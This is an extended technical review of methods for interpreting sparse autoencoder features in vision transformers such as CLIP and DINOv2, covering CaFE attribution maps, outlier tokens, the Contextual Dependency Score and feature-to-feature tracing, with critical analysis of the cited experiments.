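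A CaFE map explains the number that the SAE produces, so its usefulness also depends on how well the SAE describes the token. Results from a different network give some reason for concern. When Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on eight layers of ResNet-50, the reconstruction error in six of the layers was between 1.25 and 1.90 times the length of the original vector. Replacing every vector with zeros would have given a smaller error, equal to that length. This was the main reason they used cluster centres instead of SAE features in their later analysis of ResNet-50.

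### The insertion test

To check whether the maps find the right patches, Han and colleagues used an insertion test. It starts with a blank image, adds the patches of the original in order of importance, and records how quickly the feature's activation returns. The summary score is the area under this curve. With F for the activation, x for the full image and xₘ for the image that contains only the m highest-ranked of N patches, one can calculate it as

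area = (1/N) Σ F(xₘ) / F(x), over m from 1 to N

Suppose an image has four patches and a feature fires at patch 1, but only because patches 3 and 4 are both present.

| Order of insertion | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A good attribution map ranks patches 3 and 4 highest. An activation map ranks patch 1 highest and ties the other three at zero, so both of the other orders in the table are consistent with it.

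The test compared five rankings: one by activation and four by attribution, using AttnLRP, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients. AttnLRP gave the best results. Kim and colleagues, who presented the comparison again in 2026, reported that integrated gradients came close behind. The published curves cover layers 9, 16 and 22. Han and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CaFE "highly outperformed" the activation ranking across the layers, while Kim and colleagues wrote that CaFE "generally outperforms" that ranking.

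The direction of the result is clear, but its size is harder to interpret, partly because many patches tie in the activation map. A feature that fires at 10 of the 256 tokens leaves 246 patches with an activation of zero. The area then depends on how these patches are ordered, unless they are ranked by their scores before the ReLU. An attribution map normally gives every patch its own score, so some of AttnLRP's advantage may come from ranking patches that the activation map leaves tied.

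The average also gives little information about non-localised features. They are a minority even in the layer where they are most common, so most of the tested features were localised unless the sample was deliberately weighted towards non-localised ones. For localised features, Han and colleagues report only a "modest boost". Separate curves for non-localised features would test CaFE's intended use more directly.

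### "Despair", "Three" and "Knight Armor"

The main example is feature 6824 in layer 22, which Han and colleagues call "Despair". In one image, it activates most strongly on a patch of background floor, where nothing suggests despair, but the attribution map highlights a region of spilled pills. Han and colleagues conclude that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

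The map alone does not establish this conclusion. A high score for the pills suggests that they contributed to the activation in this image. Testing whether the feature fires *only* when both pills and a face are present would require other images, including ones with pills and no face.

Feature 14 in the same layer, "three", is a more persuasive example. Its most active tokens seem arbitrarily placed. According to Kim and colleagues, the attribution maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in another. These have little in common visually, so it would be hard to infer the idea of a number from the active patches. The word "three" in CLIP's training captions could plausibly connect them.

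Still, in most photographs of three things, those things are the main content, so a map that just highlighted prominent objects would look similar. The digit is harder to explain this way. One check would be to remove one of the three objects, or add a fourth, and see whether the activation falls.

Activation-based labelling is nearly enough to identify feature 69 in layer 20, "Knight Armor". The top images show knights in armour. The attribution maps make the label more precise by narrowing the evidence to the armour's metal surfaces and structure.

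CaFE has a clearer advantage for features that fire only at the class token. These features have no active patch to inspect, so the top images show which pictures a feature responds to but not which parts of them. For one such feature in layer 5, which responds to green images, the attribution maps highlight green regions throughout the scene. The poster by Han and colleagues gives more examples, such as "white-brown fur" in layer 5 and "low resolution" in layer 22.

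### How common are non-localised features?

Han and colleagues looked through the first 100 features of each layer and flagged those whose most active patches didn't match the attribution map. They flagged about 14% in layer 22, the highest share they report, and 1 feature in layer 5, the earliest of the seven layers in their plot. Before layer 9, the only non-localised features were class-token features.

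A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If 14 of 100 randomly chosen features are non-localised, the 95% confidence interval for the whole dictionary is roughly 8% to 22%. The sample is also less than 1% of the dictionary, which must have more than 10,000 entries because one of the published examples from layer 22 is feature 10303. The increase with depth is better supported, since chance is very unlikely to produce a difference as large as 14 against 1. But the next-highest count in the plot is 10, so it isn't clear that layer 22 has the most non-localised features.

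The interval assumes that the first 100 features are typical, and whether they are depends on the kind of Matryoshka SAE. They would not be typical in the design from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which trains the first m features to reconstruct the input on their own, for several values of m. Early features therefore learn general concepts, and later ones can specialise. The first 100 would mostly be general features, so the share of non-localised ones among them might be higher or lower than in the rest.

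The workshop version of the CaFE paper instead credits its SAE to Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. Their design reconstructs each token several times, using a different number of the strongest features each time, and combines the errors. The nesting is by number of active features rather than by position in the dictionary, so this procedure gives the first 100 entries no special role.

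Two further details suggest that the order is arbitrary. The poster by Han and colleagues describes the sample as "the first 100 random SAE features", and "Knight Armor" is number 69 in its layer, although it is not one of the most general concepts in ImageNet. The first 100 are therefore probably a fair sample, but this depends on which design the experiments used. The first version of the paper and the 2026 extension both cite earlier work on SAEs for language models at this point.

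The larger uncertainty is in the reviewer's judgement. Han and colleagues acknowledge that manual annotation is subjective and leave an automatic criterion to future work. Even a small error rate would change the count. If a reviewer wrongly flagged one localised feature in 20, a true share of 9.5% would produce a count of 14.

The criterion also assumes that the attribution maps are correct. A feature counts as non-localised if its active patches and its map disagree, but the disagreement could equally come from an inaccurate map. The paper also describes these features as ones whose most active patches "scatter across the image". This description doesn't depend on attribution, but it picks out a different group. A feature for grass may be active all over a meadow, with each token responding to the grass in its own patch. And a feature that always fires at one background patch isn't scattered,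 although its evidence may be elsewhere.

Finally, the count includes class-token features, at least in the early layers. These are a problem for activation-based labelling, but they are not evidence about whether patch tokens carry content from elsewhere in the image. The 14% is best read as a rough estimate of how often looking at active patches would mislead a person in this layer of this model. The share of patch features with distant evidence could be lower.

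### From "causal" to "concept-anchored"

In the 2026 extension, Kim and colleagues kept the acronym, now written CAFE, but changed the name to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation. The 2025 paper says that the maps show which patches "causally drive" a feature. The newer paper uses the term "attributional evidence" and describes the insertion test as a proxy for sufficiency. It presents the framework as a whole as offering plausible explanations "rather than claiming formal causal identification". The procedure for tracing a feature is essentially the same, but the group now makes weaker causal claims about it.

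The more cautious wording seems right to me.

AttnLRP produces a map by dividing up an activation according to fixed rules, without changing the image. Any causal support for the map has to come from the insertion test, which changes the image and measures the response. The test shows that the highest-ranked patches, placed on a blank background, are enough to restore much of the activation. But this result is an average over many features and images, so the method can still be wrong about the floor and the pills in one photograph. Like KernelSHAP, the test also relies on unnatural, partly blank images.

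A patch can also be enough to activate a feature without being necessary for it, as with the toy feature that needs only one of its two patches. Deletion tests check whether patches are necessary by removing them from the full image, starting with the highest-ranked. Han and colleagues tried these tests but left out the results because the activation fell to zero immediately with every ranking. According to the abstract, CaFE "more effectively recovers or suppresses" activations than the activation ranking does, but the experiments support only the claim about recovery.

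In the failed deletion test, removing the patches where a feature was most active switched it off just as quickly as removing the patches that CaFE selected. This is expected for localised features, because both rankings start with much the same patches. If it also holds for non-localised features, the feature in the "Despair" image needs the patch of floor in order to fire there. One possible reason is that a token's own patch affects what it attends to, so blanking the floor could stop the token from collecting information about the pills.

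Another possibility is that removal is too destructive to distinguish between rankings. In the residual replacement study, Kim and colleagues looked for small sets of features that account for a classification, and removing features separated their best sets from random ones much less clearly than keeping them did. Keeping only a random set preserved 27–30% of the class score, depending on the model, compared with 82–94% for the best sets. Removing a random set destroyed 78–90% of the score, compared with almost 100% for the best sets.

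Editing the image would be a gentler test than blanking patches, because the result would still look like an ordinary photograph. For "Despair", one could make four versions of the photograph: with the pills and the frown, with only the pills, with only the frown, and with neither. Bare floor would replace the pills, and a neutral expression would replace the frown. If the feature depends on both, it should fire only on the version that has both. If it also fires on the version with only the pills, it is closer to a detector of spilled pills, so "Despair" is the wrong name.

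## Shifting the crop to tell local features from global ones

Besides using attribution, one can test whether a sparse feature depends on more than its own patch by leaving the patch alone, changing what surrounds it, and checking whether the feature still fires there. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) did this in *Beyond Semantics* for the features of SAEs trained on three CLIP encoders. They started from outlier tokens, an oddity of large vision transformers.

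### Outlier tokens and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that a few of DINOv2's patch tokens have a norm (vector length) about ten times larger than the rest. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them. They appear on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background.

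Darcet and colleagues tested what these tokens contain by training linear probes, which are simple models that predict one property from a token. A probe predicted the exact grid position correctly for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch, but they were better for classifying the whole image, sometimes much better. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given a single ordinary token was right 17.1% of the time, compared with 79.1% for one given a single outlier. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

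"Vision Transformers Need Registers" added register tokens, which the model can use for storage instead of patch tokens. Models trained with registers had no outliers among their patch tokens, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model and also found outliers in much smaller models. For OpenCLIP-B, an open version of CLIP, the evidence on position was mixed. The probe identified the exact position slightly more often from outliers than from ordinary tokens (8.2% against 6.8%), but its average error was larger for outliers (6.4 against 3.9). The pixel and classification findings agreed with the original results.

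Outliers can also be moved. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced them in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten MLP neurons with consistently high activations. By copying these activations to another patch and setting them to zero elsewhere, they could put the outliers anywhere in the image or in an added blank token. Switching the neurons off lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on the stored values, but they can be stored elsewhere.

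The three groups' ImageNet accuracies, in percent, for classifiers that see only one token are:

| Model | Source | Ordinary token | Outlier token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | Darcet and colleagues | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| DINOv2, largest | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 50.0 | 68.3 | 81.6 |
| DINOv2, Large | Jiang and colleagues | 73.3 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| OpenCLIP-B | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 59.2 | 69.5 | 75.8 |

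The advantage of outliers varies between 3 and 18 points, but it is there in every row.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* that outliers have a different role, as a "texture sink" for structural information. They trained separate SAEs on register tokens and on high-norm patch tokens in layer 8 of DINOv2-small, then had a vision-language model caption the patches where each feature was most active. Captions for the register features tended to name high-level concepts, while those for the high-norm token features described texture and background.

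This doesn't seem like strong evidence against global storage. Outliers sit on background patches, so a caption of the patch will mention background whatever the token stores. The model is also a poor choice, because Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers in DINOv2-small. Varma and colleagues took the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, which selects some tokens even in a model without real outliers.

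Their ablation results are more informative about registers. Switching off the five most active register features lowered the cosine similarity of the model's representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the high-norm tokens. But switching off the five least active register features lowered it by 47.05%, so the choice of features hardly mattered. Replacing one register with its mean had almost no effect, while replacing two caused a drop of about 0.50. Varma and colleagues infer that the model fails once the disturbance exceeds what the remaining registers can absorb. The SAE's errors may also contribute, since its reconstructions of register tokens had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals.

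### Two crops and one score

Ro and colleagues suspected that a token's status as an outlier depends on its context more than on its own patch. For CLIP-B/16, which has a 14 by 14 grid, their test works as follows:

1. Resize the image to 15 by 15 patches, or 240 by 240 pixels.
2. Cut out the top-left 14 by 14 patches as one crop and the bottom-right 14 by 14 patches as the other.
3. Run both crops through the encoder and compare only the 13 by 13 patches that they share.

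The 169 shared patches have identical pixels in both crops, but their surroundings and positions differ. Each crop contains 27 patches that the other lacks, and every shared patch sits one row and one column further along in the first crop, so it receives a different position embedding.

The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) measures how far a sparse feature's activation moves between the crops. Ro and colleagues take the feature's two activation maps on the shared patches and divide each by its sum, which gives two distributions P and Q. The earth mover's distance between them is the least work needed to turn one into the other:

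EMD(P, Q) = min Σ Tᵢⱼ · dist(i, j)

Here Tᵢⱼ is the amount of activation moved from patch i to patch j, and dist(i, j) is the distance between them in patches. The score divides this by the diagonal of the shared grid and averages over the five images that activate the feature most. With p for the width of the full grid,

CDS = (1/5) Σₘ EMD(Pₘ, Qₘ) / ((p − 1)√2)

For CLIP-B/16 the diagonal is 13√2, or about 18.4 patches. Suppose a feature fires at a single shared patch in one crop and five patches to the right in the other. The distance is 5, so this image contributes 5/18.4, or about 0.27. If only half of the activation moved, the image would contribute 0.14. A single peak that lands at random in each crop would contribute about 0.37 on average, a useful reference point for high scores.

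### What moves between the crops

The experiments use CLIP-B/16, CLIP-L/14 and a version of CLIP-L/14 for 336-pixel images. Ro and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on the final layer of each, using four random patch tokens from every ImageNet training image. BatchTopK applies the Top-K rule to a batch of tokens at once, so the number of activations can vary between tokens, with an average of 30 per token.

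Before scoring features, they checked how stable the outlier tokens were on 1,000 images. They split the class token's attention to the shared patches into attention to outliers and attention to other tokens, then measured how far each part moved between crops. The table gives these distances in patches, averaged over all attention heads. The last column is the expected distance between two single tokens placed at random on the shared grid.

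| Encoder | Other tokens | Outlier tokens | Random single token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.50 | 5.39 | 6.8 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 1.33 | 4.41 | 7.8 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336 pixels | 1.49 | 5.18 | 12.0 |

Outliers clearly move a lot for a one-patch shift. In CLIP-B/16 they move almost as far as a single token placed at random would, although the comparison is loose because an image can have several outliers. Base-sized DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP 2 models gave the same ordering. (Ro and colleagues found tokens with a norm above 100 in the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-Base, a size at which Darcet and colleagues saw no outliers at the output.)

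The gap between the two columns probably overstates the difference between outliers and ordinary tokens, though. Attention to ordinary tokens is spread over most of the grid, so it can change at many patches without much of it moving far. There are only a few outliers, so replacing one can move a large share of their attention across the image. A fairer comparison would use an equally small set of ordinary tokens, such as those that receive the most attention in each crop.

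Most sparse features had low scores, with separate smaller peaks at higher ones. Ro and colleagues chose a threshold for each encoder between the main peak and the others:

| Encoder | Threshold | Features above it | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.14 | 7,247 | 29% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.20 | 4,881 | 15% |
| CLIP-L/14, 336 pixels | 0.13 | 10,445 | 32% |

With five images per feature, individual scores near the threshold are uncertain. In CLIP-B/16, a feature that stayed in place in three images and moved at random in the other two would score about 0.15 on average, just enough to count as high.

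High-scoring features fire mainly on outlier tokens. In CLIP-B/16, their combined activation averaged 83.5 on outliers and 1.7 on other tokens, while low-scoring features averaged 10.4 on outliers and 31.5 on other tokens. The difference is less clear in the 336-pixel encoder, where low-scoring features were also more active on outliers (89.3 against 50.9). So a high score seems mostly to identify features stored in tokens whose location is unstable.

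### Removing each group of features

Ro and colleagues then removed one group of features at a time by subtracting its part of the SAE reconstruction from every patch token. They normalised the result and trained a linear probe on it for three tasks. They scored segmentation by the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions, and depth by the error in estimated distance, where lower is better.

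| Encoder | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | none | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| | high-scoring | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| | low-scoring | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14 | none | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| | high-scoring | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| | low-scoring | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336 pixels | none | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.806 |
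| | high-scoring | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| | low-scoring | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Removing the low-scoring features cut segmentation scores by 38% to 55%. Ro and colleagues take this as strong evidence that these features carry local information. The drop does show that they carry something segmentation needs, but on ordinary tokens they account for about 95% of the total activation in CLIP-B/16 and CLIP-L/14, and 85% in the 336-pixel encoder. Removing that much activation would probably damage segmentation whether the features were local or global. The experiment needs a control that removes random features with the same total activation.

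The classification results are harder to interpret. Accuracy rose in all three encoders when the high-scoring features were removed, though one might expect it to fall if those features hold image-wide information. Ro and colleagues suggest that the remaining features are easier for a linear classifier to use. Another possible reason is that this classifier averages all the patch tokens, so a few tokens with very large norms can dominate the average. The information may also be redundant, in which case removing it would do no harm even if the features are global.

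Removing the low-scoring features gives better evidence that the rest hold information about the whole image. CLIP-L/14 lost only 2.5 points of accuracy, and the 336-pixel encoder gained 2.2. However, the subtraction also leaves in everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which is 10% to 18% of the variance, so the remaining accuracy can't all be credited to the high-scoring features. Small differences in the table are also weak evidence, because each number comes from whichever of five training runs did best on the validation set.

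The depth experiment provides little evidence about global information because the probe received the unedited class token alongside every patch token, which made image-wide information available in all three conditions.

### Does an unstable feature read the whole image?

Ro and colleagues interpret a low score as local scope and a high score as global scope, where scope means the area over which a feature gathers evidence. But the score only tracks where the feature fires, so a feature with a low score can still draw on evidence from across the image, and one with a high score can rely on local evidence.

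A feature could detect indoor scenes by combining evidence from the entire image and fire equally at every token. Both activation maps would then be flat, the earth mover's distance between them would be zero, and the feature would count as local. The same would happen if its activation were 2 everywhere in one crop and 0.2 everywhere in the other, because dividing each map by its sum removes the overall strength. The score does not reflect this large response to context, but reporting the change in total activation next to the CDS would show it.

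A feature can also fire at one stable place because of something elsewhere in the image. For example, a feature might fire on a face only when there are pills on the floor. If both crops contain the face and the pills, its activation stays on the face and its score is near zero. Non-localised features of the kind CaFE is used to find can therefore score low if they fire at the same patch in both crops.

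High scores can also mislead, because a near tie between patches can produce them. Suppose the network stores a value at whichever background patch looks most uniform, and two distant patches of sky are almost tied. A tiny change can reverse their order and move the activation across the image, but that move doesn't show how much of the image affects the stored value. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues make this a realistic concern, since they show that a few neurons determine where outliers appear and that the outliers can be moved at will.

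It is still plausible that features on outlier tokens are global, but the evidence comes mostly from the probes, which recovered the image's class from a single outlier. The instability adds evidence that where the model stores this information depends on context. However, the probes test whole tokens rather than individual features, so one feature of an outlier token could be global while another only helps produce the large norm.

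Ro and colleagues don't test features that fire evenly. They show high-scoring features with diffuse activations, but a diffuse pattern scores high only if it changes between crops.

### Surroundings or position?

Shifting the crop changes both a patch's surroundings and its position embedding. Ro and colleagues acknowledge both changes and count both as context, but they don't separate them. Their test with larger shifts doesn't separate them either, because moving the crop further increases both.

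Some features depend on position. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* found 18 to 24 SAE features tied to rows or columns in each of four vision transformers with absolute position embeddings. In one of these models, most of them covered a band only one or two patches wide. None of the four models was CLIP, and the SAEs used activations from an early layer, so CLIP's final layer may or may not have similar features.

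Any features that respond directly to position would mostly end up in the low-scoring group. A feature that always fires at the same grid cell moves by one row and one column relative to the image content, a distance of √2 patches. In CLIP-B/16 that gives a score of √2/18.4, or 0.077, well below the threshold of 0.14. A feature tied to a whole row moves by one patch and scores 0.054. The exception is a feature at the edge of the grid, which can drop out of the shared area in one crop and leave no map to compare. So a direct link to position can't explain most high scores, but it can make a feature look local when it doesn't respond to image content at all.

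Position could still have an indirect effect. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026), which trains one vision model to imitate several others, adopts an approximate decomposition of a vision transformer's output:

ViT(x) ≈ f(x) + g(E) + h(x, E)

The first term depends on the image x, the second on the position embeddings E, and the third on both. The calculation above covers only features that follow the second term. Through the third term, a new position embedding might change which of two distant background patches becomes an outlier, even if the surroundings have no effect.

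Two further experiments could separate the effect of position from that of surroundings. The first would run only the 169 shared patches, twice, using the position embeddings from each crop in turn, so that only position changes. The second would keep a crop in place and replace its 27 unshared patches with patches from another image, so that only the surroundings change. If the high-scoring features changed sharply in the first experiment but not in the second, their scores would reflect sensitivity to position rather than to distant content.

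A comparison with attribution maps would test the claim about scope more directly, but neither group working on these features has published one. Ro and colleagues cite the original CaFE paper but compute no maps, and Kim and colleagues don't use the CDS in their 2026 extension. Both groups trained SAEs on a CLIP ViT-L/14, so the comparison should be feasible. For each feature, one could measure the share of its attribution that comes from more than, say, three patches away from the firing token, and check whether it rises with the score. The crop test would be missing any features with low scores but widely spread maps.

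Token norms would be worth recording at the same time, because some of the non-localised features that Han and colleagues found may be features stored in outlier tokens. The "Despair" feature fired most strongly on a patch of bare floor, the sort of place where outliers appear.

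## Tracing class-token and late-layer features back to earlier features

An attribution map over patches or pixels shows where the evidence for a feature is, but not which property of that evidence matters. In a photograph of a bird with a red, spotted wing, one feature may respond to the colour and another to the spots, yet the maps for both would highlight the wing. The CaFE maps of Han and colleagues have this limit too, because the same pixels contain both the colour and the spots.

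Earlier layers may have separate features for such properties, so one can attribute the later feature to earlier features instead of to pixels. An SAE writes an earlier token as a sum of directions wₖ with activations zₖ. If g is the gradient of the later feature's activation with respect to that token, earlier feature k gets the score

zₖ · (g · wₖ)

Gradient × input can trace a later feature back to earlier features instead of pixels. Suppose the wing's token has an activation of 3 for "red" and 2 for "spotted", and the later feature rises by 0.1 per unit of "red" and by 1 per unit of "spotted". Multiplying gives scores of 0.3 and 2, so the later feature depends mainly on "spotted". This interpretation relies on the labels "red" and "spotted" being accurate, and such labels usually come from looking at the patches where each feature is most active.

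### From a prediction to class-token features

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, applied this score to the last step of CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by computing the cosine similarity y between an embedding of its final class token and the embedding of a text label. They trained an SAE with 30,000 features on that class token and gave feature j, with activation aⱼ, the score

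Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

A feature's score estimates how much y would fall if the feature were switched off. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the researchers switched features off in order of their scores, and in a second test switched them back on. They report that the output changed faster with this ranking than with one from the logit lens, a simpler method that compares a feature's direction with the text embedding and ignores how active the feature is.

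Dreyer and colleagues' study of skin cancer found a property that a pixel map would miss. A linear classifier built on a medical version of CLIP had to separate melanoma from other skin lesions, and two of the most influential features for "non-melanoma" responded to a red or pink hue in the background. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This is strong evidence that the hue affects the classifier, because they changed it in the image itself.

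When Dreyer and colleagues retrained the classifier to rely less on the red direction, one of the colour features began to count as evidence for melanoma. They note that this is medically valid if the redness belongs to the lesion. The feature's score doesn't show whether it does, so one would also need a map of where the redness is.

Cosine similarity creates a blind spot in these scores. Leaving out LayerNorm and offsets, with vⱼ for the feature's direction, x for the image embedding and t for the text embedding,

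Rⱼ = aⱼ · (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖x‖) · (cos(vⱼ, t) − y · cos(vⱼ, x))

If a single feature makes up the whole embedding, then cos(vⱼ, x) = 1 and y = cos(vⱼ, t), so the feature's score is zero. This happens because slightly strengthening or weakening the feature changes the embedding's length but not its direction. With up to 64 active features per image, this case should be rare, but the formula will still tend to underrate a feature that dominates the embedding.

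### From a class-token feature to patch features

The next step is to trace a class-token feature back to the patch tokens that feed it. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) combines this step with a way of making the result visible, called reconstructive SAE intervention. The paper starts from pairs of features that fire on nearly the same regions of nearly the same images but represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is.

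They use the large DINOv3 model and two SAEs. One has 4,096 features and describes the class token after the last layer. The other has 16,384 features and describes the patch tokens that enter the last layer. Let y be the activation of the class-token feature under study and hₚ the token of patch p. The method first computes the gradient

gₚ = ∂y/∂hₚ

and keeps the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total gradient length. For each patch feature k, with activation z(p, k) and decoder direction wₖ, it then computes a sensitivity and a total score:

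q(p, k) = gₚ · wₖ

σₖ = Σ |z(p, k) · q(p, k)|, over the selected patches p

The absolute values prevent positive and negative contributions in different patches from cancelling. They also mean that σₖ doesn't show whether a patch feature supports or suppresses the target. The method keeps the K patch features with the highest scores and combines their directions into an edit:

vₚ = Σ q(p, k) · wₖ, over the K features k

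hₚ′ = hₚ + s · ‖H‖ · vₚ / ‖V‖

Here ‖H‖ is the overall length of all the patch tokens together, ‖V‖ is the overall length of all the vectors vₚ together, and s sets the strength of the edit. The edited tokens pass through the last layer and then through a decoder network that reconstructs images from DINOv3's patch tokens. In one example, raising a class-token feature turned a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

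A small example shows how the selection differs from using the gradient directly. Suppose the gradient at one patch is (2, 1), and three patch features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and activations 0.5, 3 and 0. Their sensitivities are 2, 1 and 2, and their scores are 1, 3 and 0. With K = 1, the method edits the token along (0, 1), the direction of the only feature that is both strongly active and relevant. The third feature scores 0 because it is inactive in this image, though it would affect the target if it were active.

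How patch features are ranked matters a lot in practice. When Gu and colleagues ranked them by sensitivity alone and kept 128, 96% of those were inactive in all the selected patches. Edits along those features worked at small strengths but became unstable sooner as the strength increased.

### Steering with features and with the gradient

Gu and colleagues compared this sparse edit with a dense one, which moves the same patches by the same total amount along the gradient gₚ itself. They used 128 class-token features and five photographs per feature from NABirds, a dataset of bird species. They measured the change in the target feature directly after the last layer, and again after decoding the tokens into an image and feeding that image back into DINOv3.

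| Edit | Strength s | Change in final patch tokens | Target change before decoding | Target change after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense gradient | 0.01 | 4,164 | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 256 patch features | 0.01 | 442 | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| Dense gradient | 0.03 | 16,025 | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 256 patch features | 0.03 | 1,576 | 99.8 | 33.9 |

Inside the network, the dense gradient edit moves the target feature about three and a half times as far as the sparse edit, as expected, since the gradient is by definition the steepest direction for a small step. The sparse edit does better only after decoding, and only at the larger strength, where the dense edit makes the image collapse. The last layer amplifies the dense edit about 30 times and the sparse edit about 3 times, so the dense edit probably produces tokens unlike any the decoder was trained on.

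The sparse edit's greater stability is therefore mainly evidence that SAE directions stay close to realistic tokens. This stability makes them better for producing pictures, but it isn't evidence that they capture the feature's causes more accurately than the gradient does.

Two other measurements are more relevant to the trace. When the sparse and dense edits moved the target by similar amounts, the sparse edit disturbed other class-token features less, provided it combined more than 32 patch features. The scores also clearly identify patch features that influence the target. When Gu and colleagues edited the highest-scoring patch features, the target changed by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features and 0.01 for the lowest-scoring ones. The edits to the top features were about four times as large as those to the random ones, but even per unit of edit their effect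 was roughly ten times as large.

The resulting lists can still be unhelpful as explanations. For all three class-token features that Gu and colleagues break down, the top patch feature is number 14716. It fires across the image but most strongly on the background, and they interpret it as a sign that an object is present elsewhere. For one of the three targets, it scores 79 and the runner-up scores 25. It may well influence all three features, but it can't explain how they differ. Multiplying by the activation favours such features because the formula counts the whole activation, which averages 340 for this feature in the selected patches, including whatever part is normal for any photograph.

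### Do the reconstructions help to predict activations?

To test whether the edited pictures are useful explanations, Gu and colleagues asked an evaluator to predict a feature's activation on new photographs. They did this for features of patch tokens rather than the class token. To edit one such feature, they multiply its activation by γ and add only the resulting change to the token:

hₚ′ = hₚ + (γ − 1) · z(p, k) · wₖ

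The rest of the token stays as it was, including everything the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The test used 1,000 features for each of four datasets and two encoders, with five pairs of photographs per feature. The two photographs in a pair have similar overall representations in the encoder, but one activates the feature at least six times as strongly as the other. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was given one of several kinds of explanation and had to choose the photograph with the higher activation. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent for two of the datasets.

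| Explanation | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top examples and reconstructions | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and bottom examples | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

On NABirds with DINOv3, adding reconstructions to the top examples raised accuracy by 1.9 points. The gain is small but probably real, since accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder. Two smaller runs on NABirds gave different accuracies for top examples alone (70.6% and 63.4%) but similar gains from adding reconstructions (1.5 and 2.0 points).

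Ordinary photographs with low activations helped much more. Adding these bottom examples raised accuracy on NABirds with DINOv3 by 6.7 points, and they need neither a decoder nor an edit. Reconstructions added another 1.8 points, so they seem to contain some information the photographs lack.

On ImageNet with DINOv3, adding reconstructions to the top examples lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are coarse, which makes the right photograph easier to identify without reconstructions. That would explain why the reconstructions didn't help, but not why accuracy fell. Some reconstructions may be misleading. When Gu and colleagues fed edited images back into the encoder, patch features moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, compared with 87.0% for class-token features.

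The test also provides limited evidence about non-localised features, because Gu and colleagues excluded every feature with more than 20% of its activation on the background. A feature like "Despair", which fires on a patch of floor because of something elsewhere, would probably fail this filter. Looking at active patches is most misleading for such features, and the test doesn't show whether reconstructions would help with them.

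### Where the trace stops

Tracing a class-token feature to patch features covers only the final layer of a 24-layer network. The patch tokens that enter this layer have already passed through 23 rounds of attention. If the trace leads to a "white tail" feature at some patch, the evidence came from the token at that patch, but it may have originated elsewhere in the image. Likewise, the 80% of patches selected by gradient length are positions in the token grid rather than regions of the photograph.

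The decoded image shows which appearance the decoder associates with the edited tokens, but it doesn't identify the original evidence. A decoder trained on natural images will probably render properties together if they usually occur together. To find the original evidence, one could attribute the activation of each main patch feature to pixels, as CaFE does, or repeat the feature-to-feature step through all the earlier layers.

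### Interlayer concept attribution

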